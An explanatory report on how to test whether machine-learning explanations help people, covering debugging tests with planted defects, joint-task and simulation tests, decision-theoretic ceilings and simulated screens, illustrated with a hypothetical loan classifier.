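# Testing whether model explanations help people: finding defects, working with AI and predicting the model

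## What the three tests ask of people

Explainable AI develops ways of showing people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Researchers evaluate these explanations by computing a score, asking people for their opinion, or running a study in which people carry out a task with and without explanations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls studies with people human-in-the-loop evaluation. This report covers three kinds of test. In a debugging test, people look for a model's defects or errors. In a joint-task test, they do a task with an AI's help, and the study varies the kind of information the AI gives them. In an imitation test, often called a simulation or simulatability test, they try to predict the model's outputs after seeing explanations of it.

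A model here is a program that turns an input into an output using a rule learned from training examples rather than written by a programmer. A classifier is a model whose output is one of a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers also give a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that should reflect how likely the label is to be right.

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide on loan applications. It takes an applicant's income, debts, years in the current job, missed payments and postcode, and outputs "approve" or "refuse" with a confidence score. It is right about most past loans that were not in its training data. But a factory closure caused a run of defaults in one district during the years the training data cover, and the classifier now outputs "refuse" for nearly everyone who lives there, including people who would repay. Neither the output nor the confidence score reveals this fault,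 because "refuse, 0.91" looks the same whether missed payments or a postcode produced it.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation here means anything shown to a person to account for the model's output, other than the output itself and the model's confidence. The studies use four main kinds.

Feature attributions score how much each part of the input counted towards the output. A well-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier without access to its insides. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, typically by removing parts of it at random, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum g to the results by making this quantity small:

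Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the model's output on the altered copy z, z′ records which parts of the input that copy still has, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the list short enough to read. In the LIME paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. For a refused loan, the list might be postcode −0.42, missed payments −0.08 and income +0.05.

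For images, an attribution is usually a heatmap. One way to make it is with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. On a chest X-ray, the map might highlight one corner of the left lung. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that attributions show which parts of the input mattered but not how the model used them. Different attribution methods can also give quite different answers for the same prediction.

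Prototypes and nearest examples explain one case by showing another. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built a classifier that compares each input with a set of learned typical cases and outputs the label of the closest one. That typical case serves as the explanation. With an ordinary classifier, researchers can look up the most similar past case that received the same label, or the most similar one that received the other label. A case with the other label is more useful for finding the loan fault, since it could show that the closest approved application had the same income and debts but came from the other side of the river.

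Concept scores describe the input in terms a person might use, such as "steady employment: 0.8". Some models compute these scores first and derive the output from them, while other methods look for signs of a concept inside an existing model. If someone has to list the concepts in advance, the scores won't reveal the loan fault unless the list includes "district".

A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) collected two kinds for yes/no questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" One is step-by-step reasoning that leads up to the answer, and the other is a justification that the model writes once the answer is fixed. If the bank used a language model, the applicant might read "I refused this application because the debts are high relative to income." A model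 can generate that sentence whether or not the debts affected its decision.

### One classifier, three tests

In a debugging test, an inspector receives a stack of applications with the classifier's outputs and confidences, and some inspectors receive explanations as well. They have to say whether the bank should use this classifier and, if not, what is wrong with it. The researchers know the right verdict because they built the fault in themselves, which makes it a planted defect. (In another version of the test there is no planted fault, and people pick out the individual outputs that are wrong.)

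Ribeiro and colleagues describe a real fault of the same type. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out test posts. LIME's lists showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class. It is a good demonstration, but the people reading the lists had invented the method. A debugging test measures how often other people reach the same conclusion with no hint of what the fault is.

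In a joint-task test, the loan officer instead has to judge whether an applicant will repay. The officer sees the application and the classifier's output, with or without an explanation, before deciding. The right answer depends on whether the borrower actually repaid, so researchers can use only past loans with known outcomes, which restricts them to loans that a bank granted. Overreliance is accepting the classifier's output when it is wrong. Complementary performance occurs when the officer and the classifier together do better than either does alone.

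In an imitation test, the applicant's answer is right if it matches the classifier's decision, whether or not that decision is sensible. In forward simulation, the applicant sees a new application and predicts the decision. In counterfactual simulation, the applicant already knows the decision on one application and predicts what it would be if something on the form, such as the postcode, changed.

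If the classifier refuses a person in the marked-down district who would have repaid, the inspector should count the refusal as a symptom of the fault, the officer should override it, and the applicant should predict it. Someone can be good at one of these tasks without being good at the others. An applicant who has worked out the district rule can predict most of the refusals there and still be no better at judging who will repay. An officer may make better decisions only because the explanation served as a reminder to check for missed payments, without learning anything about the classifier. An inspector who has found the postcode fault may still not know how the classifier treats applications from the rest of the country.

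### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluation into three levels, which are the usual way to classify these choices.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do all or part of a real task, such as loan officers reviewing loan files or doctors making diagnoses. It directly tests how well the system serves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by humans help other humans do the same task.

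Human-grounded evaluation keeps real people but simplifies the task. Lay participants are easier to find and cost less, and the researcher can control conditions, such as time pressure, that a working bank would not let anyone change. Both simulation tasks come from this level of evaluation. In the original forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, regardless of the true answer. In the original counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say what to change to get a different, desired one. Hase and Bansal reversed this task by making the edits themselves and asking people to predict the new output, because this scales better than collecting and checking people's own edits. Most later studies use their version, as does the definition above.

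Functionally grounded evaluation measures a formal property of an explanation, such as how few features it uses, instead of testing the explanation on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate when human experiments had already validated the kind of model being evaluated, but they also allowed it when a method was immature or when testing on people would be unethical.

Each of the three tests can be run at more than one level. A joint-task test is application-grounded when loan officers work on their own bank's files, and human-grounded when online participants work with a shortened form. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that the claim match the evaluation. A result from online participants supports a claim about people in general on a simplified task, and extending that claim to the bank requires further argument.

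### Why a faithfulness score or a good rating is not enough

Much of the literature tests explanations without people and reports faithfulness (also called correctness or fidelity), which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model. A common way to estimate it is to remove the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and measure how much the output changes. For example, if blanking the postcode changes the output from "refuse" to "approve", an attribution that ranks postcode highest scores well.

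That establishes something about the explanation and the classifier. To gain anything, the applicant still has to notice the postcode entry, take it seriously, work out which postcodes count against people, and apply that to the next form, and any of these steps can fail. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran an experiment in which unfaithful explanations could not be the reason people failed. They generated artificial curves, each containing either a peak or a valley that determined its class, and highlighted the stretch of curve where it lay. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the simulated AI's label on 20 more. With fully correct highlights, they averaged 69%, where guessing gives 50%. Of the 51 people in that group, 23 got at least 80% right, while many of the others stayed near chance. The highlight marked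 the relevant stretch of curve, but participants had to work out for themselves which feature mattered there.

Faithfulness still mattered in that experiment. When only 70% of the highlighted area covered the right stretch, the average fell to 54%. A misleading explanation can therefore do harm that a faithful one avoids, but even a faithful explanation can fail to help many people.

User ratings have a different weakness, which is that they only record how an explanation struck someone. An applicant who reads that high debts led to the refusal may find the explanation clear, complete and satisfying, yet still wrongly predict the model's decision for a neighbour with no debts. Hase and Bansal collected both ratings and predictions, and found no evidence that the explanations people rated higher were more helpful for predicting the model.

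### With the explanation, minus without it

What remains is to measure performance. The effect of an explanation is

effect = performance with the explanation − performance with everything else unchanged

Barez and colleagues write out this difference for two of the tests. In an imitation test, it is the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. In a debugging test, it is the probability that a person fixes an error with the explanation minus the probability without it. For decisions, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) calls the causal effect of providing an explanation its behavioural value. The paper also describes a formal value, which researchers can calculate before anyone takes part.

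Measuring an explanation's effect requires keeping everything else unchanged. In an invented example, officers who see only the application decide correctly on 62% of files, those who also see the classifier's output and confidence on 71%, and those who see an explanation as well on 74%. The explanation's effect is 3 percentage points. Without the middle group, the measured difference would be 12 points, 9 of which come from the output and confidence. The files, instructions, time allowed and pay must also be the same across groups.

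Random assignment applies to the people too. If officers could choose whether to see explanations, the diligent ones might choose them more often, and their diligence would look like an effect of the explanations. Deciding by coin toss prevents this, because skill, patience and experience then have no systematic link to who gets explanations. The groups will still differ by chance, but that difference tends to shrink as the number of people grows, and researchers can use statistics to estimate its likely size.

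A randomized study can measure only the effect of what differs between its groups. Baer and colleagues randomly assigned 200 people to four degrees of correctness, and every group saw highlights of some kind. Their results therefore show the effect of correctness, but not how much better people did than they would have with no highlights.

Instead of comparing different people, a study can compare rounds within one person. In Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. Each person serves as their own baseline, so differences in ability largely cancel out and a study can use fewer people.

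Hase and Bansal seem to go too far in attributing any improvement in the second round only to the explanations. By then people have also studied the examples twice and seen the test inputs before, which might raise their scores, and they are more tired, which might lower them. Scores can also change through regression to the mean, since someone who was unlucky in the first round will tend to score closer to their usual level in the second, with or without help. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that their largest gains came from groups that had started above the average or barely below it. Regression to the mean therefore probably doesn't explain their main results, but the check doesn't rule out an effect of practice.

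Adding a group that does both rounds without explanations would separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of repetition. If people with explanations in the second round go from 60% to 70%, and people without them go from 60% to 66%, the explanations account for 4 points of the 10-point gain and repetition for the other 6. Randomly assigning people to these two groups combines the strengths of comparing the same people across rounds and comparing separate groups.

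Another way to deal with practice is to have half the participants begin with explanations and half without, but this works badly when the explanation teaches something that lasts. An inspector who learns about the postcode in the first round still knows about it in the second, when the explanations are gone. With a single planted defect, a study has to compare different inspectors, or else give the same inspector a second classifier with a different fault.

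## Before recruiting: can an explanation make a difference here?

If people do no better with explanations than without, the explanations may be poor, or the task may have left almost no room for improvement. Researchers can estimate that room before recruiting anyone. Guo and colleagues write the study as a decision problem and calculate the best score anyone could reach with the information available.

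### The study as a decision problem

A decision problem has four parts, shown here for the loan officer:

- The state is the fact that the officer has to judge and cannot yet observe, which is whether the applicant will repay.
- The actions are the available choices: grant or refuse.
- The payoff u(a, s) is the score for taking action a when the state is s. The simplest version gives 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one.
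- The information, or signal, is everything the officer sees before deciding, such as the application, the classifier's output and an explanation.

Researchers also need data on how often each signal occurs with each state. For loans, old files with known outcomes could supply it.

The other two tests fit the same form with a different state. In a debugging test, the state is whether the classifier has the fault. In an imitation test, it is the classifier's output. The form requires only that a true answer exists and that people are unsure of it when they decide. Asking people whether they feel they understand a classifier doesn't qualify, because no external fact determines which answer scores higher.

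Now imagine an ideal reasoner who knows all these frequencies, works out the probability of each state after seeing a signal v, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. This reasoner's average score is

R(V) = Σ P(v) · max over a of [ Σ P(s | v) · u(a, s) ]

where the outer sum runs over signals and the inner sum over states. Nobody who sees the same signals can do better on average. With no signal at all, the ideal reasoner has to choose one action and stick to it, which gives the baseline score R(∅).

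Guo and colleagues use these scores to define three quantities:

theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅)

human-complementary value = R(X) − R(H)

behavioural value = B(with the explanation) − B(without it)

X is the input that people see, H is the decisions they make without the explanation, and B is the average payoff that real people achieve. R(H) is the score the ideal reasoner would get after seeing only people's decisions instead of the input. Estimating R(H) requires a pilot group who never see an explanation, and estimating the behavioural value requires the full study.

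### A worked case: 100 models

Suppose inspectors must accept or reject each of 100 loan classifiers, 70 sound and 30 faulty, and score one point for each correct verdict. Accepting all of them scores 70, so R(∅) = 70. The inspectors also see each classifier's outputs on a sample of applications. Some classifiers refuse applicants from across the region, while for others the refusals are concentrated in one district.

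| | Sound | Faulty | Best verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: refusals from all over | 57 | 3 | Accept | 57 |
| Group B: refusals bunch in one district | 13 | 27 | Reject | 27 |

The best policy scores 84, and the theoretic value is 14 points. This value depends on the task, not on any particular explanation, so if it is close to zero, the researchers should look for another task.

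The inspectors may already use much of this information. Suppose that without explanations they accept 61 sound and 11 faulty classifiers and reject 9 sound and 19 faulty ones, which scores 80 points. Most of the classifiers they accept are sound and most of those they reject are faulty, so an ideal reasoner who saw only their verdicts could do no better than follow them. R(H) is therefore also 80. An explanation that adds no new information can gain them at most 4 points, and detecting such a small effect takes a great many participants.

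A low score doesn't always mean that people lack information. Suspicious inspectors might accept 32 sound and 2 faulty classifiers and reject 38 sound and 28 faulty ones, for a score of 60. Most of the classifiers they reject are sound, so an ideal reasoner who saw their verdicts would accept everything and score 70. These inspectors could gain up to 24 points, but they could gain 10 of those without an explanation, just by learning that 70 of the 100 classifiers are sound. For this reason, Guo and colleagues treat a behavioural value above the theoretic value as a sign of poor task design.

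The theoretic value depends on the payoffs as well as the frequencies. If rejecting a sound classifier costs 3 points, rejecting group B earns 27 − 39 = −12, while accepting it earns 13. The best policy is then to accept everything, and the theoretic value falls to zero. If instead accepting a faulty classifier costs 5 points, the best policy without information is to reject everything, which earns 30 points. The best policy with information earns 42 + 27 = 69, so the theoretic value rises to 39. When researchers don't know the right payoffs, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the theoretic value for a range of payoffs and reporting the smallest result.

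People may also know things that the recorded input leaves out. A loan officer who met the applicant might have noticed something that isn't in the file. Researchers can check for this by giving the ideal reasoner both the file and the officers' decisions. If the score rises above R(X), the officers know something extra, and the higher score is the proper ceiling. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) takes a similar approach, valuing each signal by what it adds to the decisions people already make, without assuming they are rational.

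### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns an explanation Z computed from the input X and the prediction Ŷ:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction. The proof uses a theorem by David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the state, the new signal is worth no more than the original in any decision problem. An ideal reasoner can compute the explanation from the input and the prediction, so also having the explanation is worth no more, and can ignore it, so having it is worth no less. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who sees everything the model sees. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, already called explanations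 a "garbling" of the input and the prediction.

Explanations can still help people even though they add nothing for this reasoner, just as a pocket calculator can. Any benefit has to come from helping people use information they already have. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this could work. An officer who skims a long file gets only a rough idea of what it contains, and a short list that puts missed payments first may make them easier to notice. Another officer may weigh the file correctly but choose erratically when tired. An explanation could help that officer judge whether the classifier is right about this applicant, and so when to follow it. Someone who knows nothing about lending or the classifier's record would gain nothing from such a list because they would have nothing to check it against. That person needs to be told something like "the classifier is right in nine out of ten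 cases like this one".

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reach a related result using causal diagrams. Once people can see the prediction, an explanation derived from the model alone can't help them judge the correct answer, or whether the model is wrong, unless they already know something about the task. Their example is an alien who knows no human language and sees the word "basketball" highlighted in an article. The alien can learn that the model connects the string with the sports section, but can't tell whether that connection makes sense. The choice of participants for a joint-task test therefore affects how much explanations can help, so researchers should measure what those participants know about the task.

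The explanation improves the alien's predictions of the model, which seems to conflict with Proposition 1. But Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner knows from the start how inputs and outputs are related, while participants in an imitation test are trying to learn this. The theoretic value is therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation could teach someone about a model.

In some studies, the proposition's premises don't hold. For example, if officers see a one-page form while the classifier uses the whole file, they may learn something new from a list that mentions missed payments.

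The other exception matters for debugging tests. The proof treats the model as fixed, but in a debugging test people are judging the model itself. Two classifiers can refuse the same application, one because of missed payments and the other because of the postcode. LIME runs altered copies of the application through each classifier, so its two lists would differ, and nobody could work out that difference from the application and the refusal alone. The proof doesn't seem to cover this case. In the example above, LIME's lists might split group B into 14 classifiers that look fine (11 sound, 3 faulty) and 26 that rely on the postcode (2 sound, 24 faulty). The best possible score would then be 57 + 11 + 24 = 92, and inspectors who score 80 could gain 12 points instead of 4.

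One of Guo and colleagues' demonstrations is an audit of this type. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, and the task was to say which kind of model had produced a text. The explanations described the model's most active internal features, found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that are easier to label. With three features, the explanation alone gave an ideal reasoner nearly all the available value. But when a language model played the analyst, its decisions improved by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five.

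### A medical example

Guo and colleagues also consider a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and forgoing it scores 0.5 either way. They used data from hospital records and chest X-rays, and the disease was heart dysfunction, as indicated by blood tests. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score, so better use of the X-rays could make a real difference.

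They then measured how much of that value the explanations provided on their own, R(Z) − R(∅), for LIME, SHAP (a feature attribution method that divides the model's output among the features by a rule from game theory) and two kinds of nearest example. The nearest examples provided more than the attributions, but all four were far below 0.12. A doctor would still have to read the X-ray, and the explanation could only help them do so.

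The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which would mean that unaided decisions capture almost none of the available value. This is weak evidence about doctors, because the "human" decisions came from a rule applied to findings in radiology reports, such as an enlarged heart. No doctor chose whether to do a biopsy with or without an explanation, so the example doesn't measure behavioural value.

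Calculating a ceiling for X-rays is also hard. Every image is unique, so a reasoner who had memorised which image went with which patient would score perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar images into clusters and keeping only clusterings that score almost as well on fresh data. The resulting ceiling applies to someone who sees only the clusters. A radiologist who notices differences within a cluster could beat it, so a low estimate for complicated inputs doesn't prove there is no room for improvement. Guo and colleagues therefore want the later study to show participants the clustered version too, which is hard to imagine with X-rays.

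A reanalysis of earlier studies gives the method some support. People judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive had a lot to gain from explanations and did improve with them, while people judging the sentiment of product reviews had little to gain and barely changed. Publishing the calculation before running the study would be a stronger test.

### Training an algorithm on what participants would see

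Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose a more practical screen called SimEvals, short for simulated evaluations. It has three steps:

1. For each question in the planned study, record what a participant would see (the input, the explanation and perhaps the model's output) together with the right answer.
2. Train a separate algorithm for each kind of explanation, and one for no explanation, to give the right answers. This corresponds to the practice phase of a human study.
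3. Test each algorithm on new questions. Higher accuracy means that the display holds more usable information about the answer.

If the question is whether a model has a fault, the right answer is the same for every case from that model. Researchers therefore have to train many models, some with the fault and some without, and use a set of cases from one model for each question.

They tried this on three tasks, taking the human results for the first from Hase and Bansal's study. For the other two, they recruited 20 people per display, who each answered 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions without it. Besides LIME and SHAP, the displays included Anchors, which gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same output, and a GAM, a model that adds up one curve per feature and so can serve as its own explanation.

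| Task | Display | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Say whether raising one feature raises the output | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Say whether the training data had a fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
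| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The algorithm had 16 training examples in the first two tasks and 1,000 cases per question in the third. The fault in the third task was that some high earners' ages had been missing and were replaced with the average age.

In each task, people did best with the displays that the algorithm did best with. The most helpful explanation differed between tasks. LIME was the only explanation that helped with the second task and was of little use for the third, while SHAP did the opposite. A researcher who had picked the best-known method could easily have picked the wrong one. The screen can also help researchers decide how many cases to show people. With SHAP, the algorithm detected the data fault 63% of the time from a single case, 84% from 10 cases and 99.8% from 100, so the researchers showed people 1,000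 cases at once in scatter plots.

SimEvals can find a benefit where Proposition 1 rules one out for an ideal reasoner, because the algorithm learns from a limited number of examples. In the first task, its accuracy without explanations rose from 82% to 89% as the number of examples grew from 16 to 1,000. Researchers should therefore train the algorithm on about as many examples as people will get for practice.

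### Why passing the screen is not enough

The algorithm's accuracy shows that the explanations contain the information, but people may still fail to extract it. With LIME on the data fault, the algorithm reached 76% accuracy while people performed at chance. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, many of the people who saw fully correct highlights also failed to extract the information.

People also bring their own ideas about what an explanation means. They can easily take a positive SHAP score for a feature to mean that raising the feature will raise the output, which it doesn't imply. An algorithm can learn from feedback to ignore a misleading score. In the second task, people who saw SHAP scores averaged 41%, which is worse than guessing but not clearly worse than the 49% average among people who saw no explanation. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar,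 2023) describes a case where the harm was clear, in which participants matched documents in a simplified version of assigning papers to peer reviewers. Those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made worse decisions than those who saw only the model's score, though most believed the highlights helped. Neither R(X) nor a screening algorithm can reveal this kind of harm, because extra information never makes an ideal reasoner's decisions worse.

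A display can also pass the check for the wrong reason. In the first task, the LIME display included the result of LIME's weighted sum, which nearly reveals the answer. When the display showed only the feature weights, the algorithm's accuracy after 16 examples fell from 94% to 86%.

Failing the screen is more informative if the algorithm is a capable learner and people don't have important knowledge it lacks. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared SimEvals with a study of professional fraud analysts, using the same card transactions. It measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. The algorithms lost between 7.1% and 10.3% with the three kinds of explanation and 9.7% without, and the margins of error overlapped. The analysts lost between 9.7% and 11.6% with explanations and 9.2% without. Explanations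 did not reliably help either the algorithms or the analysts.

This agreement is weak evidence for the screen, since a screen too noisy to detect anything would have agreed too. On individual transactions, the algorithms predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's score did. Martin and colleagues also checked whether the algorithms were just copying that score and ignoring the rest of the display. Every algorithm beat the fraud model, so none was only copying. But the algorithm without explanations beat it too, so this doesn't show that the others used the explanations.

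More recent screens use a language model in place of the participant, with no training. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), simulated participants reproduced 6 of the 9 statistical outcomes from part of a human study. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to compare concept explanations on a large scale. Its results are meant to justify investing in human studies, not to replace them.

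Language models pose a separate problem because they often know the task already. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted a text classifier's outputs on test cases, half of which the classifier had got wrong, so always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, the simulators scored above 70% when given only the task description and the class names, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations then changed little. In one comparison, the average score was the same whether the description of the "dentist" class was about dentistry and teeth or about professors and scholarships.

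Hiding the class names behind labels like "Class 1" blocks this shortcut, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the hidden name. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that only named the hidden class, and it beat every real concept method. They recommend including such a dummy in any screen of this kind, along with plenty of cases that the classifier gets wrong. A real method that can't beat the dummy may owe its score to revealing the class name.

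### Which test suits which purpose

Which test to use depends on who will use the explanations and what for. Chen, Feng and colleagues note that a loan officer needs to judge the truth about an applicant, while a developer is mostly interested in the model's errors. An applicant may care more about how the model decides. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) also separates several kinds of usefulness, each with its own experiment. These include whether people still understand the model after the explanations are removed and whether they distrust it on unfamiliar inputs.

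| Purpose | What people have to judge | Test | Check before recruiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a model is fit for use | Whether it has a fault | Debugging test with a planted defect | Do outputs alone give the fault away? Does the explanation differ between sound and faulty models? |
| Catch individual mistakes | Whether this output is wrong | Debugging test on single outputs | How many mistakes do people catch from the output and confidence alone? |
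| Make better decisions | The truth about the case | Joint-task test | How far are unaided decisions from the best possible score? Do people know enough to question the model? |
| Know when to distrust a model on unfamiliar cases | Whether to follow it this time | Joint-task test that includes such cases | Does the model fail on them often enough to measure? |
| Foresee a decision on a new case | The model's output | Forward simulation | Does the explanation leak the output? Can people guess it from the right answer? |
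| Find out what would change a decision | The output after a change | Counterfactual simulation | Do the changes alter the output often enough that "no change" is a poor guess? |
| Learn something that lasts | Any of these, with the explanations gone | The matching test, with a final phase without explanations | Is there a pattern that people could learn in the time available? |

An auditor may need explanations to help with more than one task. An auditor checking whether a bank's classifier discriminates by district has to predict how it treats applicants who differ only in their postcode, and recognise when a refusal is a mistake. Counterfactual simulation measures whether explanations help with the predictions, and a debugging test on single outputs measures whether they help with spotting the mistakes.

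## Debugging tests with planted defects

The paper that introduced LIME included an early debugging test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

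The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. The students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier was right about eight of the photographs, but it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators independently read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

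The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. A second look at the ten photographs probably wouldn't have doubled the number who mentioned snow, so the explanations very likely helped people see the pattern. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Every student saw the same bad classifier, so distrust was always the right answer, and some students may have changed their minds because they were asked the same question twice. The classifier's two mistakes were also a strong hint, and 17 of the 27 students already distrusted it before seeing any explanation.

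A test that avoids these problems has seven steps, shown here for the loan classifier:

1. Choose a defect, such as refusing people because of their postcode.
2. Plant it, for example by altering the training data so that nearly everyone from one district defaults.
3. Prove that the trained classifier relies on the postcode.
4. Train a sound classifier on the unaltered data and prove that it doesn't.
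5. Randomly assign inspectors to see the outputs and confidences alone or with explanations as well.
6. Ask each inspector for a verdict and a reason.
7. Score both, keeping the results for faulty and sound classifiers apart.

### Choosing a defect and planting it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort defects by where they enter.

| Where the defect enters | Examples | One way to plant it |
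|---|---|---|
| Training data | A spurious correlation, or wrong labels | Put each dog breed on its own background, or shuffle the labels |
| The model | Weights reset by accident, or a layer frozen during training | Reset the last layer |
| Inputs at the time of use | Inputs unlike the training data, or images prepared in a different way | Show breeds that the model never saw |

A spurious correlation is a feature that appears with a label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it, such as the snow behind the wolves.

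Some explanations look much the same whether or not the model has a particular defect, so a study that asks people to find that defect with them can't produce a useful result. Adebayo and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images for a classifier of birds and dogs. For a mislabelled image, they compared the heatmap from this classifier with the heatmap from one that had learned the right label. The pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, on a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical. When the researchers reset the upper layers of an image classifier, several methods, including Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that passes back only positive signals), still produced much the same heatmap.

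Other defects are too easy to find without an explanation. A classifier trained on random labels gets most of its answers wrong, and anyone who can recognise a beagle will notice. Spurious correlations suit a debugging test better because the model stays accurate as long as the correlation holds. (Researchers also plant hidden behaviour in language models, which calls for a different kind of test.)

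### Proving that the model relies on it

Planting a correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) trained classifiers to detect one object from each of 13 pairs of everyday objects, varying how often the other object appeared with it in the training images. For 5 of the 13 pairs, accuracy on a balanced set of images hardly fell even when the two objects almost always appeared together in training. Those classifiers had apparently learned to recognise the right object. Researchers who didn't check whether a classifier used the planted correlation would wrongly record a missed defect when a participant approved one of these.

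One check is to show the model the spurious feature alone. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues placed all the birds against a sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. When they ran the classifier on the backgrounds alone, it gave the matching label 97% of the time.

A later paper by some of the same researchers turns this idea into a number. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define the spurious score of a model for a signal (the planted feature) and the class j that it went with in training:

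spurious score = P(the model outputs j once the signal is added | it did not output j before)

Researchers could take 200 applications that the loan classifier approves from outside the marked-down district, change only the postcode to one in that district, and count how many the classifier then refuses. If it refuses 180, the score is 180/200, or 0.90.

Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85 for any planted signal, and normal only if its score is below 0.1 for every signal and every class. These cut-offs make the right verdict clear, but they restrict the study to extreme cases. A loan classifier that scored 0.5 would treat many applicants unfairly, yet it would count as neither spurious nor normal. A low score rules out only the signals the researchers tried, so a model labelled normal may still have another fault.

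### Why the study needs a sound model

Suppose that inspectors examine 100 faulty and 100 sound loan classifiers, with these invented results:

| | Faulty classifiers rejected (hits) | Sound classifiers rejected (false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60% | 20% | 1.10 |
| With explanations | 75% | 45% | 0.80 |

A study that used only faulty classifiers would report that explanations raised detection by 15 percentage points. But the inspectors also reject 25 more of the sound classifiers, and their overall ability to tell the two kinds apart has fallen. The last column measures that ability:

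d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. d′ is 0.253 − (−0.842), or about 1.10, without explanations and 0.674 − (−0.126), or 0.80, with them.

The measure d′ is based on the idea that an inspector feels some amount of suspicion about each classifier and rejects it if the suspicion passes a threshold. d′ is the difference between the average suspicion for faulty classifiers and for sound ones, in standard deviations, and it is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged. If the inspectors without explanations had lowered their threshold until they caught 75% of the faults, they would have rejected about 34% of the sound classifiers, compared with 45% for the inspectors who saw explanations.

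This still matters when missed faults are heavily penalized. If approving a faulty classifier loses 5 points and rejecting a sound one loses 1, the inspectors lose 220 points without explanations (40 × 5 + 20) and 170 with them (25 × 5 + 45). But stricter inspectors with no explanations would lose only 159 (25 × 5 + 34). Telling people to be more suspicious is free and would work better than the explanations.

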